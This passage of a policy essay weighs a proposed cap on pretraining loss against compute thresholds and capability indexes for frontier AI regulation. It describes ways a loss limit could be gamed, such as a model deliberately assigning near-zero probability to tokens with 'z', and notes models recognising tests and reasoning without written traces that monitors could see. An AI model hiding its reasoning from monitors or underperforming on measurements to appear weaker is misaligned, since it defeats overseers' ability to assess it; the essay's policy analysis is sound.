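Pachocki's proposal would apply earlier. Labs would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", where perplexity means pretraining loss. In practice, a lab whose base model reached the limit would have to stop improving it until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

According to 机器之心's summary, he favours this measure because one number covers a broad range of abilities and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Labs can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. They can also measure it before RL, a stage he considers potentially risky.

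*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare between labs, it isn't connected to tests that would show what action to take, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, for instance, are hard to compare because they come from different test texts. Mowshowitz replies that comparisons within one model family matter most at first. A limit could then apply to each lab's improvement over its own earlier models.

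Kaplan, who calls loss an excellent research tool, has three objections to using it as a limit.

His first point is that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL. A loss limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In Ivanov's study of open-weight models, about half of the progress came from improvements outside base-model loss. If leading labs were similar, a freeze on loss would roughly halve the rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller if labs moved their researchers to RL, or larger if RL soon stopped improving the same base models.

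Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or test the model on text formatted slightly differently from its training data. Each change could raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. Developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look worse on a capability index, a developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the model's capabilities.

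Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter "z". Suppose 0.5% of the tokens in the test text contain a z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. Each of these tokens then has a loss of about 20.7, and together they raise the average loss by about 0.1. On OpenAI's scale, that would offset more than two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model would still be nearly as useful to a programmer.

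An auditor could catch something that crude, but subtler changes to the training method would be harder to challenge because developers routinely make such changes for legitimate reasons.

The safety objection is the most contested. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to lead labs to combine smaller base models with very heavy RL, or even to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He argues that RL is the riskier way to gain capability. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and if one rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can amplify that behaviour.

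As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where a lower score is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

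Another limitation is that the comparison shows how behaviour changed with the base model, but not how it changes with the amount of RL when the base model is fixed. A lab could test his claim more directly by giving copies of one base model different amounts of RL and comparing their behaviour.

A stronger base model also carries a risk, because it may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without written reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Both arguments are plausible, and neither company has published evidence that settles which risk is larger.

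Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple freeze on loss for a few months would be better than no limit but worse than other ways of slowing development. They would accept it as one part of a larger set of rules.

Kaplan proposes such a set. It keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index measured after post-training, so that RL counts. It also adds tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Independent evaluators working inside the labs would test unreleased models. He also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research.

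This combination measures progress much better than loss alone when labs substitute other methods for pretraining. A lab that replaced pretraining with RL would show less progress on loss but just as much on the index. The measure of research speed could also detect better scaffolding for AI researchers, which may not affect ordinary benchmarks. But Kaplan's set is a list of things to track, and to turn it into law, someone would have to choose the limits and decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

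### Why keep compute as a first filter?

Training compute has an advantage over these alternatives because the developer chooses it before the run begins. A regulator can therefore ask for a safety plan while there is still time to change it. SB 53 uses this by covering anyone who has started to train a frontier model. Loss can't be measured until training is under way, and capability tests come later still.

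Caputo argues that large runs are also hard to hide, but outsiders may not be able to estimate their total compute precisely. Before McCandlish's statement, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now considers a figure a quarter of that. An error that large wouldn't stop outsiders from telling a frontier run from a university experiment, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could make a much more precise estimate.

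A compute threshold can make errors as a first filter if later tests correct them. Suppose a law required capability tests for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposed heavier duties only on models that proved dangerous. The developer of a harmless model would then face only the tests, and the law would no longer miss a dangerous model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold should therefore be low, and officials should be able to add models that fall below it, as the European Commission already can.

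California may move in this direction. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The recommendations also include emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January.

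Officials would have to keep lowering even this filter as training methods improved. A filter based on all the computing power available to a developer might last longer, because pretraining, RL, experiments and inference use much the same chips. The 2023 order had a rule of this kind alongside its threshold for models, requiring anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, to report it. Moving compute from pretraining to RL wouldn't have changed the cluster's capacity, and neither would training ten models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each instead of one with 9 × 10^26. Officials would have had to adjust the rule for developers that rent their chips or spread them over many smaller sites.
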